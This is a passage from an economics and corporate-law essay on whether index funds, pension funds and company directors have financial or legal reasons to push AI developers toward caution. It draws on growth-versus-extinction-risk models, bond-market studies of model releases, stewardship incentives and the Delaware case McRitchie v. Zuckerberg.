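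A larger collapse would spread beyond technology. AI-related investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis figures that Morningstar cites. If that spending stopped, builders and equipment makers would lose orders, and companies that sell to them and their workers would then lose sales too. In a Bank of America survey reported by Hindustan Times' *Stock market warning* (2026), fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk (an unlikely but very costly event) facing the market.

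Whether this is a reason to slow developers down depends on what would cause the collapse. If competition is leading them to build more data centers than customers will ever pay for, building fewer now would reduce later losses. But that is a case for spending less, and a company can spend less without testing its models any better. If share prices instead depend on a steady stream of better models, slower releases could trigger the collapse the investor fears.

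Political backlash gives a diversified investor a better reason to care about safety. When one developer's accident leads to strict rules for the whole industry, its rivals and suppliers also lose value, and an index fund owns many of them. Given AI's present weight in the portfolio, avoiding those losses could easily be the largest part of *D*, the gain to other companies from caution. Backlash can also make harm to people who own no shares reduce shareholders' returns, because the people harmed can vote for stricter rules.

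Hera Hyeonseo Lee, writing in ProMarket in May 2026, gives a reason to expect less backlash. Millions of American workers hold index funds in their retirement accounts, so any measure that lowers the value of big technology companies also shrinks their savings. Voters would see that loss on their statements and hold politicians responsible, while the measure's benefits would be spread out and slow to arrive. If Lee is right, public anger will lead to rules more slowly, and a developer that causes harm will reduce the value of the rest of the portfolio by less.

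### Job losses that raise profits

Job displacement can harm shareholders who depend on wages without reducing the value of their portfolios. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI developer, models AI's effects on the US economy up to 2030. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

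If output without AI is 100 and workers keep their 60% share, workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. In the extreme scenario, workers receive 59.4 and owners 72.6, so income from capital is about 80% higher than without AI, while workers as a group are slightly worse off. Shareholders in listed companies would not collect all of the increase, because some goes to owners of private businesses and some has to pay for new equipment. Even so, the outcome would be bad for an index fund only if there were a large loss somewhere else.

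Outcomes for workers also vary widely around the average. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five people in cognitive occupations, such as managers and office staff, is unemployed. Wages in those occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34% higher.

Job displacement could reduce the portfolio's value if people who lose their jobs spend less. Korinek and colleagues don't model this effect, financial disruption or catastrophic risk, so their results can't rule out a loss from lower spending. They also don't assign probabilities to their scenarios. In the mildest scenario, AI adds only 1.6% to output by 2030, and profits and wages change much less.

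Lee argues that the workers AI is most likely to displace are often the ones who depend most on investment returns, because low wages leave them little else to retire on. Their interests as savers and as workers then conflict. Someone who earns $60,000 a year and has $50,000 in an index fund would be worse off after a year without work if AI eliminated their job and doubled the fund. A pension fund that judged AI only by investment returns would count the gain but not the lost wages.

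Lee also says that a retirement fund tracking the S&P 500 puts about 40% of its money into ten companies. Many savers are less exposed than this, because the usual default is a target-date fund, which shifts from shares to bonds as the saver ages.

### Investment losses without social harm, and the reverse

In *Silicon Boundaries*, Thomä and Caldecott (2026) build a framework around this gap between investors' losses and society's. They define a Silicon Boundary as a threshold beyond which the harm AI and related technologies do to social stability outweighs their benefits. They sort possible futures by two risks: transition risk, the danger that money invested in AI is lost, and societal risk, the danger that the technology pushes society past those thresholds. The approach comes from climate finance, where investors separate the cost of cutting emissions from the damage warming does.

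| Scenario | Investment losses | Harm to society | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldilocks | Low | Low | Benefits more than offset the harms |
| Luddite | High | Low | Regulation, consumer backlash and poor economics hold AI back |
| Gilded Cage | Low | High | AI spreads unchecked and leaves a two-tier economy |
| Icarus | High | High | AI spreads unchecked, systems fail and the technology sector loses too |

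Whether an investor has a financial reason to want caution depends on which future it would prevent and which would replace it. Caution that turned Icarus into Goldilocks would benefit both the investor and society. Caution that turned Gilded Cage into Luddite would spare society harm but cost the investor money, and universal ownership offers no financial argument for it unless Gilded Cage's harms would fall heavily on the portfolio's other companies. The framework cannot show whether they would, because transition risk covers only AI-related investments and Gilded Cage has winners and losers in many industries. A diversified investor would still have to work out the net effect on the portfolio.

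Thomä and Caldecott roughly estimate that mental health costs already equal about 2% of US GDP and that political instability might cut global growth by 10%. Households and public health services would bear much of the mental health cost, so only part of it would reduce profits. The thresholds also have no numbers yet. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* page lists 45 boundaries in nine categories and describes the work of defining workable thresholds as still under way. For now, investors can use the scenarios to clarify their beliefs about AI, but not to estimate the value of caution.

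### Extinction and the price of a share

Human extinction would destroy every portfolio, but the risk of it carries surprisingly little weight in a financial calculation. The price of an asset depends on what it will pay in each possible future and on how much investors would value the money there. Nobody would be left to spend money after extinction, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) assigns those payments a value of zero. Other things equal, investors who see a 1% chance of extinction in the near future would therefore pay about 1% less for every long-lived asset.

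A saver with $50,000 in an index fund would count that 1% chance as a loss of $500. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that a typical American would be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, so the portfolio loss reflects only about 1/200 of the harm to this saver.

People could also lose control of AI without going extinct. A share would then be worth something only if courts still enforced ownership and companies still paid dividends to people. An investor cannot diversify away that risk, because every share depends on the same institutions.

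### Growth against risk

Delay has a price too, since it postpones whatever growth AI would bring. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares that growth with the risk of extinction. In the simplest version of the model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of ending humanity. Society should continue as long as

*δv* < *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

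Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and that the yearly risk is 1%. Society should then stop running the AI once *v* reaches 10. If extra money loses its appeal slowly (the logarithmic case), that takes 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses its appeal faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 (a common assumption in economics), society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start in either case. Jones made up both risk figures, and the most useful result is how sharply the answer changes between them.

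An investor that counts only money is much less cautious than anyone in these examples. For that investor, *v* equals 1, because the only loss it counts from extinction is lost consumption. With growth at 10%, it would accept any yearly risk below 10% and would never choose to stop. Under the returns test, a universal owner could therefore support a gamble that almost all of its beneficiaries would refuse.

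Later work pays more attention to making AI safer than to stopping it. In most of the cases in Jones's 2025 chapter, society could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if it gave no weight to future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety research. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to Jones's model. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, its author found that some pause was optimal under certain assumptions.

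Acemoglu and Lensman reach a cautious conclusion without putting any value on lives, so their model fits an investor more closely. They assume that people care only about average gains and losses. In their model, AI may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to give it up. Waiting is valuable because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one.

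Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that AI has such uses, that if it does, there is a 10% chance of disaster each year, and that a disaster would leave half of the sectors using AI stuck with it. A sector that adopts AI now has a 1% chance (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5) of getting stuck each year, so it should adopt only if this year's gain exceeds 1% of the total loss from being stuck. After ten years without a disaster, the 20% has fallen to about 8%, and the gain need only exceed about 0.4% of that loss. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up as years pass without a disaster.

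Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the possible damage is large and grows with AI's abilities, faster technological progress is usually a reason to adopt AI more slowly. A more capable technology does more harm if it goes wrong, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay gives up little of their value. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A universal owner would also count the damage to its other companies, but would still ignore damage to democracy that cost those companies nothing.

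### What bond and share prices show

Investors have a lot of money at stake, so market prices might reveal whether they expect AI to either transform the economy or wreck it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued, in a post they later developed into a paper, that interest rates should rise in either case, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon. Interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either such AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

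Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields, the annual returns that buyers earn at current prices, fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

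In a standard model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth, or that they see less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or else lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. They could rule out the second as the full explanation because the ratio between the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds also changed. Extinction would make both kinds of bond worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect that ratio.

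Other economists think yields could fall even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in models of this kind, gains may go to people who hold risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question the pessimistic reading, arguing that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

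A fall of a tenth of a percentage point in yields raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%, although it also raises the present value of the pensions that a pension fund owes. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares. None of this suggests that investors expect new models to damage the rest of the market. But AI companies make up so much of the S&P 500 that their gains could hide losses at other companies. A study of *D* would need to track those other companies separately.

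High prices for AI shares do not prove that investors expect AI to go well, either. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, describes an economy in which people buy these shares as insurance. A sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household 25% poorer. AI shares pay more when this happens. If the chance of such an advance is 1% in each period, their price-to-dividend ratio is roughly twice that of other shares. The risk of extinction shrinks this premium, because households that do not survive cannot use the payout. AI agents wrote the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen warns in the preface that another of its results, on why households might want to block AI, holds only if there is no risk of extinction.

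### Shareholders who want to stay alive

Hart and Zingales argue that companies should serve whatever their shareholders value, a view Gosling traces to work by Michael Jensen and William Meckling in the 1970s. On this view, shareholders can count losses that prices leave out. For the saver with $50,000 in an index fund, a 1% risk of extinction would count as a loss of about $100,000 instead of $500. The worker who lost a job to AI could also count the lost wages.

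The argument is strongest for harms that money cannot undo. A shareholder who dislikes a company's pollution can sometimes use the dividends to pay for a cleanup, but no dividend can compensate for extinction. The argument also does not depend on diversification, because someone who owned shares in a single developer would want to survive just as much as someone who owned the whole market. It is therefore a different theory from universal ownership, even if both lead shareholders to vote the same way. The law also treats non-financial aims differently from financial ones.

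Shareholders would still disagree about how much risk to accept. In Jones's model, people with low incomes have more reason to gamble on rapid growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them. If votes are proportional to shareholdings and the wealthy own most shares, shareholders might choose more caution than the public would. Jones also finds that people should accept much larger risks from AI if it also produces medical advances that lower death rates. So a shareholder with an incurable illness might reasonably vote for speed, while a healthy thirty-year-old in the same fund might reasonably vote for delay.

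## Whether index fund managers share their clients' interest in caution

People who invest through an index fund do not normally vote the shares it holds. The firm that manages the fund votes for them, and it collects the same fee whichever way it votes. So even if caution at AI developers would make the fund's investors better off, the manager may have little reason to press for it.

### What a manager earns from better stewardship

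Index fund managers charge a very small percentage of the assets they manage, so they keep only a tiny part of any gain their stewardship produces, as Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) point out in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*. Suppose a campaign for safer releases raises the combined value of all listed companies by $20 billion, and one manager's funds own 5% of every company. Its clients gain $1 billion, while the manager, at an annual fee of 0.05%, collects $500,000 a year in extra fees.

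If the gain lasts forever and the manager discounts future income at 7%, those fees are worth about $7 million today. A campaign costing between $7 million and $1 billion would therefore benefit the clients but lose the manager money. In the earlier notation, clients want action when *p*(*mD* − *sC*) > *k*, but the manager wants it only when about 0.007 × *p*(*mD* − *sC*) > *k*, which requires an expected benefit of more than roughly 140 times the cost.

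The manager also has to pay for the campaign out of its own fee income. It earns no bonus when the portfolio rises, as Bebchuk and Hirst explain in Shareholder Forum's *Index Fund Stewardship* (2018). Vanguard is a partial exception because its US funds own it, so no outside shareholders collect a profit. But its spending on stewardship raises the funds' costs, and low costs are Vanguard's main selling point.

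Competition further weakens an index fund manager's incentive to press AI developers to slow down. If one manager pays for a campaign that raises the value of an index, rival funds that track the same index rise by the same percentage, and their managers spend nothing. The manager that paid can't advertise a better return, so each of the Big Three (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) would rather one of the others paid.

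Condon replies that such models of managers' incentives should count gains across the whole portfolio, which can cover the cost of intervening at one company. Big managers also hold similar portfolios, so their interests are similar, and they can work through coalitions such as Climate Action 100+, which presses companies to cut emissions. Gordon likewise thinks that reducing market-wide risk suits a large index fund manager's business.

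When the stakes are high, fees can give a manager enough reason to press for caution. If a manager holds $5 trillion of shares and caution raises their value by 1%, its fees go up by $25 million a year. That would pay for a large team even if every rival contributed nothing. The argument that fees are too small to motivate managers is therefore much stronger when applied to fixing one badly run company than to reducing a danger to the whole market. But the manager would have to believe that caution would raise share values by that much. If a delayed release caused AI shares to fall, the loss would appear in its funds the same day, and nobody could show that the delay had prevented an accident.

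### Small teams and technical questions

Bebchuk and Hirst found that the Big Three spent a negligible fraction of their fee income on stewardship and had private conversations with only a small minority of the companies in their portfolios. By their estimates, which Harvard Magazine reported in 2020, BlackRock spent fewer than four days of staff time a year on each company. Its chief executive, Larry Fink, had promised in 2018 to double the stewardship team within three years. Even if that doubled the time to eight days, it would be very little time to find out whether a developer had tested a new model properly, and the staff would need technical training.

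Inattention also affects how executives behave. Gilje, Gormley and Levit study whether common ownership gives executives a reason to consider harm to other companies when some investors aren't paying attention. They find that growth in index investing can weaken that reason under certain circumstances. The weight *λ* that an executive gives to a rival's profit could fall as common ownership rises, if the new owners are the ones who pay least attention.

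In *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?*, Goshen and Hamdani question more broadly whether index fund managers are competent to address climate change, even though it threatens the whole market. They argue that cutting emissions requires a different target, strategy and system of monitoring at each company. Index fund managers prefer measures they can apply everywhere, such as standard disclosures or industry targets. Hedge funds know how to design a plan for one company, but they campaign only when they expect its value to rise. Goshen and Hamdani don't think environmental activists, specialist directors or investor coalitions can fill the gap either.

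How far this applies to AI depends on what the manager asks developers to do. An index fund manager couldn't tell Alphabet how to test a model for dangerous abilities. But it could ask every developer to publish its test results and let outside experts check them, a uniform measure of the kind that suits index fund managers. Gordon asks even less of managers. He wants them to support, and only sometimes to start, shareholder initiatives that reduce market-wide risk. A pension fund or a specialist group could write the shareholder proposal, and the manager would only have to judge it.

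An index fund manager that tends to side with executives will find it harder to judge a call for caution fairly. Bebchuk and Hirst found that the Big Three's votes favored management, and they attribute this to what a manager stands to lose by quarreling with executives.

### What a manager could lose

Companies, including large technology companies, choose who manages their employees' retirement savings, and index fund managers compete for that business. Bebchuk and Hirst argue that managers have a reason to adopt voting policies that executives like, because they want to keep their contracts and win new ones. A manager with a reputation for being difficult could lose business at many companies, so this influence doesn't require a threat or a favor at any one of them.

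BlackRock also invests in AI outside its index funds. In 2024 it started a partnership with Microsoft and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, to finance data centers and their power supply. Nvidia advised the partnership and later joined it. The partners planned to raise $30 billion from investors and, with borrowing, to spend up to $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion.

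Private funds charge much more than index funds, so a manager earns more in fees from a dollar in a private data-center fund than from a dollar in an index fund. The table compares the two using invented amounts and typical fees.

| Source of income | Fee rate | Income per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stewardship adds $1 billion to clients' shares | 0.05% | $0.5 million |
| A company moves a $10 billion retirement plan to the manager | 0.05% | $5 million |
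| Caution adds 1% to $5 trillion of clients' shares | 0.05% | $25 million |
| Clients put $10 billion into a private AI infrastructure fund | 1% | $100 million |

A slower AI industry could reduce the fund's returns and make the next one harder to sell, though it wouldn't eliminate the $100 million, because investors in private funds usually commit their money for years. This doesn't prove that BlackRock's stewardship staff vote with data centers in mind, and a separate division runs its infrastructure business. But the firm as a whole may have more to lose from a slowdown than its index fund fees suggest. In an annual letter to shareholders that Investment International reported, Fink wrote that companies with the data, infrastructure and capital to use AI at scale stood to benefit disproportionately. He worried that too few people would own a share of the gains.

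Funds that promise to invest responsibly create another conflict between managers and clients. Goshen and Hamdani note that managers sell these funds as a way to do good without giving up returns. That promise was hard to keep in 2022, when oil and gas shares rose 57% while the S&P index fell 19%. A responsible fund could still hold companies that owned both oil wells and wind farms, so a manager could keep its oil profits by supporting them, even if splitting the two businesses would have been better for investors and the climate. Similarly, a manager might accept an AI developer's published safety policy because it lets responsible funds keep the developer's shares, whether or not the policy changes any release.

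Politicians can also punish managers. *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?* reports that some politicians blamed the big managers' climate votes for high gasoline prices. According to ECGI's review of Condon's 2025 lecture, antitrust suits by conservative state officials have discouraged managers from engaging with companies, even though the claims may fail. *Universal ownership* (Docherty 2024) also describes aggressive attempts by companies to silence their investors. A manager that voted to slow American AI developers could expect politicians to accuse it of helping China.

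*Stewardship Theater* (2022) goes further and explains big managers' votes mainly by politics. On that theory, they aren't trying to improve companies' performance at all. Bebchuk and Hirst are less sweeping and accept that some managers want to do the right thing, and that all of them want clients and the public to see them as responsible owners. If so, public concern about AI could push managers toward caution, at least in votes that attract attention.

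Index fund managers' clients disagree among themselves. Texas's Permanent School Fund withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock in 2024 because it objected to the firm's environmental policies. In 2025 the Dutch pension fund PFZW withdrew about €14 billion, partly because it thought BlackRock was doing too little about climate change. A manager with clients like these can lose business by taking either side on AI, and voting with management is usually the least conspicuous choice. Rose questions whether even investors who care only about returns would want their managers to sacrifice one company for the others, given how uncertain the net gain is.

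### Funds with opposite interests

One manager may run some funds that would gain from caution and others that would lose from it. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2023) identifies this conflict as one of three limits to the idea that index fund managers will maximise the value of whole portfolios. Tallarita assumes for the sake of argument that managers serve their clients faithfully, so anyone persuaded by Bebchuk and Hirst that they do not should be even more pessimistic.

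Tallarita estimates how a cut in emissions that costs oil companies $1 trillion and gains other companies $1.2 trillion would affect the 20 Big Three index funds with the largest stakes in Exxon. State Street's S&P 500 fund, which has $411.5 billion in assets, would gain $2.6 billion. Its energy fund has $25.3 billion in assets but would lose $4.2 billion, because the losses are concentrated in a few hundred oil companies while the gains are spread over more than 11,000 others. Vanguard's and BlackRock's funds would gain overall, but State Street's would lose. If smaller companies got proportionally more of the benefit, most of the 20 funds would lose, since they hold mainly very large companies.

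The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose that caution lowers the value of AI companies by 10% and raises the value of all others by 12%. A $1 trillion fund that tracks the S&P 500, with 48.68% of its money in AI companies, gains about $13 billion. A $100 billion technology fund that holds only AI companies loses $10 billion. Together, the manager's clients gain about $3 billion, but the manager owes a separate duty to each fund and may not help one at another's expense. In principle, it should vote the two funds' shares in opposite directions, but Tallarita says a central office usually decides how all the funds vote.

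Condon thinks the conflict is manageable because managers normally vote all their funds the same way and can usually give a business reason that fits the company they are pressing. Tallarita answers that if managers openly harmed energy companies to benefit other companies, investors would leave the energy funds and might sue. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, expect managers to do roughly what Condon describes, acting alone and presenting each request as good for the company. But they doubt this will achieve much, because serious cuts in emissions require some companies to lose. A manager that has to justify every request this way could ask an AI developer to avoid lawsuits or protect its reputation, but couldn't openly ask it to give up a profitable release.

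The other limits Tallarita identifies apply to AI to varying degrees. One is that index funds can influence only part of the economy. Listed companies contribute only about a quarter of US GDP, and among 253 listed oil, gas and coal companies, those in which insiders own more than 5% make up two thirds of the total value. Unlisted AI laboratories and founders with large voting stakes limit index funds' influence in the same way.

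Index funds also count only a fraction of the harm, partly because investors discount the distant future heavily. Tallarita considers a fund that owns 1% of the economy and could help prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2100. The fund would pay between $1 billion and $2 billion in 2023 if it used the 2–3% discount rates that many experts favor for society, but no more than $55 million if it used the stock market's 7% rate.

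This objection is weaker for AI if the damage would come soon. To prevent $1 trillion of damage ten years away, the same fund would pay about $5.1 billion at the investor's 7% discount rate and $8.2 billion at society's 2% rate. The investor's figure is 62% of society's, compared with less than 3% in Tallarita's climate example. The objection still mostly holds for dangers that might take generations to appear.

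Tallarita also worries that faith in shareholders could reduce support for laws. In an experiment the article cites, conservatives and moderates who read about companies' climate efforts became more supportive of reducing emissions in general, but less concerned about climate change and less willing to support some regulations. If people reacted similarly to news of investors restraining AI developers, a campaign that achieved little could still delay regulation.

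### Pension funds and sovereign funds

Asset owners avoid several of these problems. A pension fund that owned 0.3% of every company would gain $60 million for its members from the $20 billion campaign described above, while the manager with 5% would gain $500,000 a year in fees. But the manager would have nearly 17 times as many votes, and the pension fund would still have a reason to let other investors pay for the campaign.

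Condon adds that a traditional pension fund pays all its members from one pool, so it has no technology fund whose investors need separate protection. Trustees may also have to treat younger and older members fairly, which gives them a reason to consider distant risks. Quigley argues that because managers' incentives differ from their clients', asset owners end up paying for conduct that damages their own long-term interests.

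Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the clearest contrast to the Big Three. It invests for one client, the Norwegian state, has no pensions to pay on fixed dates, and votes its own shares. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. IEEFA's *Universal owner wealth erodes as carbon pollution takes toll on investments* estimates that the fund's holdings in five large polluters imply a carbon-related drag on performance of $5.6 billion a year, or 0.36%. IEEFA campaigns for a faster move away from fossil fuels, so the estimate is best treated as an example of how such an owner might count costs. The fund would keep whatever it saved by reducing those costs, whereas an index fund manager would earn only a small fee on the savings.

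Politics affects asset owners too. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical exclusion rules of the country's sovereign wealth fund while the government reviewed them, partly because ministers feared that the rules might force the fund to sell its largest technology holdings. A public pension fund in the United States may answer to elected officials who want local data centers. And a fund that can't afford the pensions it has promised might prefer a risky boom to slower, steadier growth.

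An asset owner that hires a manager can try to influence the manager instead of the developer. It can make stewardship on AI a condition of the contract, as PFZW did with climate, or take back the right to vote.

### Voting choice and divided teams

Index funds don't need votes to track an index, and American Affairs notes that their power to vote comes entirely from the law. Letting clients choose how votes are cast therefore doesn't interfere with the investment, and it goes some way toward giving the vote to the people who bear the losses. But few individual savers have done so, and most clients who do choose from a menu of ready-made policies, so a saver who wanted caution on AI would usually need one of those policies to favor it.

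The managers have also begun to divide their voting. BlackRock has two in-house teams, one voting the shares held by its index funds and the other voting those held by funds whose managers pick shares. Vanguard announced in 2025 that it would split its investment business between two subsidiaries with separate stewardship teams, and planned to complete the change in 2026. State Street offers a separate stewardship service for clients who want more attention to sustainability.

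How this affects a proposal for caution depends on how the managers would have voted. Suppose the Big Three cast 25% of the votes and a proposal needs half the votes to pass. The last column of the table shows how much support it needs from other shareholders. In the second row, clients cast a fifth of the Big Three's votes themselves and vote as other shareholders do. In the third row, the managers' remaining votes are also split evenly between teams that disagree.

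| Who controls the Big Three's votes | If the managers favor caution | If the managers oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| The managers, voting as a bloc | 33% | 67% |
| Clients control a fifth | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Clients control a fifth, and the teams disagree | 50% | 50% |

Because the Big Three index fund managers usually side with management, breaking up their voting bloc would probably help campaigners for caution at present. But it would hurt any campaign that had already persuaded the managers, and campaigners would lose the chance to win a quarter of the votes by persuading three firms.

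Voting choice also leaves private meetings with developers to the fund manager. A developer's executives may listen less closely to a stewardship team that controls fewer votes, and most of the clients who now control those votes hold too few shares to get their own meeting.

Separate voting teams could ease the conflict between funds, but only if managers divided them by what the funds own. BlackRock's index team no longer has to consider the interests of the firm's stock pickers, but it still votes on behalf of both funds that hold the whole market and funds that hold only technology companies.

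## What AI company directors owe to diversified shareholders

A fund manager that wants an AI developer to be more careful has to persuade the developer's board. The directors have their own fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the people whose affairs they manage. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. Many of those shareholders also own shares in hundreds of other companies, and until 2024 no Delaware court had said explicitly whether directors should take those other holdings into account.

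### The suit against Meta's directors

In October 2022, James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder and corporate governance campaigner, sued the company's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a trial court that specialises in company law. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that promotes stewardship for diversified investors, supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

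In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), McRitchie argued that "stockholders" must mean diversified investors, because prudent investors diversify, and that Meta's directors therefore had to run the company in whatever way was best for the whole economy. The judge, Travis Laster, called this the diversified-investor model and contrasted it with the single-firm model, under which directors serve shareholders only as investors in that company.

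The complaint relied on press reports about leaked internal documents. Meta's own research had found, for example, that using Instagram more made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. McRitchie claimed that damage to public health and political stability lowers the value of a shareholder's other investments. Alexander's *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* explains that he did not claim that the directors owed anything to Instagram's users or that the conduct had cost Meta money. Meta had money to spend on prevention. In 2021 it bought back more than $44 billion of its own shares, while the board put its safety spending at $5 billion.

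McRitchie also argued that the directors had a conflict of interest because they owned too much Meta stock. Mark Zuckerberg's shares were worth about $67.6 billion, and outside directors had to own at least $750,000 worth. When Delaware directors have a conflict, they may have to prove to a court that their decision was entirely fair. Under McRitchie's theory, shareholders could have demanded that proof for Meta's whole business model.

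McRitchie asked the court to change Delaware law if it did not already work this way. To make the change less drastic, he proposed a pilot that would apply the new duty only to systemically significant companies, meaning those with an outsized effect on the economy. A leading AI developer would be an obvious candidate.

### Why the court dismissed it

Laster dismissed the case on 30 April 2024, mainly because Delaware Supreme Court rulings that bind the Court of Chancery already assume the single-firm model. One of these rulings concerned the sale of the cosmetics company Revlon in the 1980s. Revlon's board favored a bidder that promised to support the price of notes the company had issued, and the Supreme Court held that the board should have sought the best price for the shares. Kahan and Rock point out that Revlon had recently issued those notes to its own shareholders in exchange for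 some of their stock. Many shareholders would probably have gained from the promise as noteholders, but the court gave no weight to that gain.

The conflict argument failed for a similar reason. Delaware courts usually welcome directors who own a lot of the company's stock, because such directors gain when the other shareholders do. Laster also traced the single-firm model to early cases such as an 1832 New York ruling that directors could be personally liable for gambling a coal company's capital on the stock market.

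Laster took the problem of externalities seriously but thought company law was the wrong way to address it. Delaware has about a million people and cannot make anyone incorporate there, so companies that disliked a duty to the whole economy could leave. Regulation works better, and Delaware law supports it by treating directors as disloyal if they knowingly break the law for profit, even when the profit exceeds the fine. If a statute required a developer to finish certain tests before releasing a model, its directors would be disloyal if they chose to skip the tests and pay the penalty.

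The diversified-investor model could also harm customers, since an owner of rival companies gains when they compete less on price. The duty McRitchie wanted might have required directors of AI companies to test more carefully, but it might also have required them to avoid a price war.

Laster left one way open. A company can adopt the diversified-investor model in its charter, the founding document that sets its basic rules, by any of these routes:

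- A purpose clause can limit the company to businesses that don't profit at the economy's expense. A shareholder could ask a court to declare anything outside that purpose void.
- A clause on powers can require the directors to use theirs only for the benefit of diversified investors.
- A clause on duties can state that directors owe them to shareholders as diversified investors.

Laster was not ruling on such a charter, so a later court might read these clauses differently. They are also much easier to adopt when a company is founded than afterwards. In Delaware, the board must propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, so an index fund could not impose one on an unwilling developer. At Meta, an amendment would also need Zuckerberg's votes.

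The ruling comes from a trial court, and the case history published with the opinion lists no appeal, though such lists can be incomplete. Orrick's *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors' Fiduciary Duties* (2024) describes the question as new to Delaware and possibly to the country. Orrick defended Meta, but Laster also found no earlier Delaware decision that explicitly stated the single-firm model.

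### The argument over the single-firm model

Kahan and Rock defend the model by arguing that a company's shareholders share only one interest, the company's value. Some also own shares in its rivals or suppliers, while a founder may own little besides the company's stock. If directors had to serve all these outside interests, they could justify almost any decision, and shareholders would find it hard to hold them to account.

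The model also protects small shareholders from large ones. Kahan and Rock cite an 1877 Georgia case in which a majority shareholder wanted a company to stop charging tolls on its bridge. A free bridge would have benefited that shareholder in other ways, but the court blocked the plan because the company had to run the bridge for the profit of all its shareholders. A diversified majority that made a developer give up profits to benefit the majority's other holdings would harm an employee whose savings were all in the developer's stock in much the same way.

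Alexander, who runs The Shareholder Commons, argues that the single-firm model defeats the usual reasons for putting shareholders first. One reason is to encourage people to risk their capital, but most investors take that risk through diversified portfolios, and many institutions have a legal duty to diversify. Another is that pursuing profit directs resources to where they do the most good, but this isn't true when a company profits by damaging the rest of the economy.

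Kahan and Rock accept part of this. Their defense assumes that other laws make companies pay for the harm they do, and for AI that assumption is weak. But they doubt that a country unable to agree on regulation would agree to rewrite company law. A duty that applied only to listed companies would also encourage developers to stay private, where index funds have no votes. The court in the Meta case could not decide whether the conduct had reduced the value of anyone's portfolio, because it had to take the complaint's allegations as true when ruling on whether to dismiss it.

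Gordon, replying to Kahan and Rock in 2023, says that no pure single-firm model exists. Diversified investors already press companies to adopt standard governance rules, such as putting every director up for election each year, even though some companies would do better without them. Courts also let boards accommodate controlling shareholders. In one case, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed an oil company to make its subsidiary pay large dividends with money the subsidiary could have spent on exploration. Gordon asks why boards should not be allowed to accommodate diversified shareholders too. One answer is that the subsidiary's other shareholders received their share of the dividends, whereas someone who owned stock only in an AI developer would get nothing in return if it made a sacrifice for other companies.

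### Business judgment and the duty of oversight

Directors have a lot of freedom even under the single-firm model. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a decision on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that it was best for the company. A shareholder who can't rebut that presumption will almost always lose, however badly the decision turned out.

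The rule lets a board look well beyond the next quarter's profits. A company that keeps damaging the economy may become a pariah, which is bad for its own shareholders, so directors can and should consider such harm when they judge what will make the company valuable in the long term, though they may not treat other companies' welfare as an end in itself. McRitchie claimed that the single-firm model forbids directors to consider harm to the economy, which Laster called a caricature.

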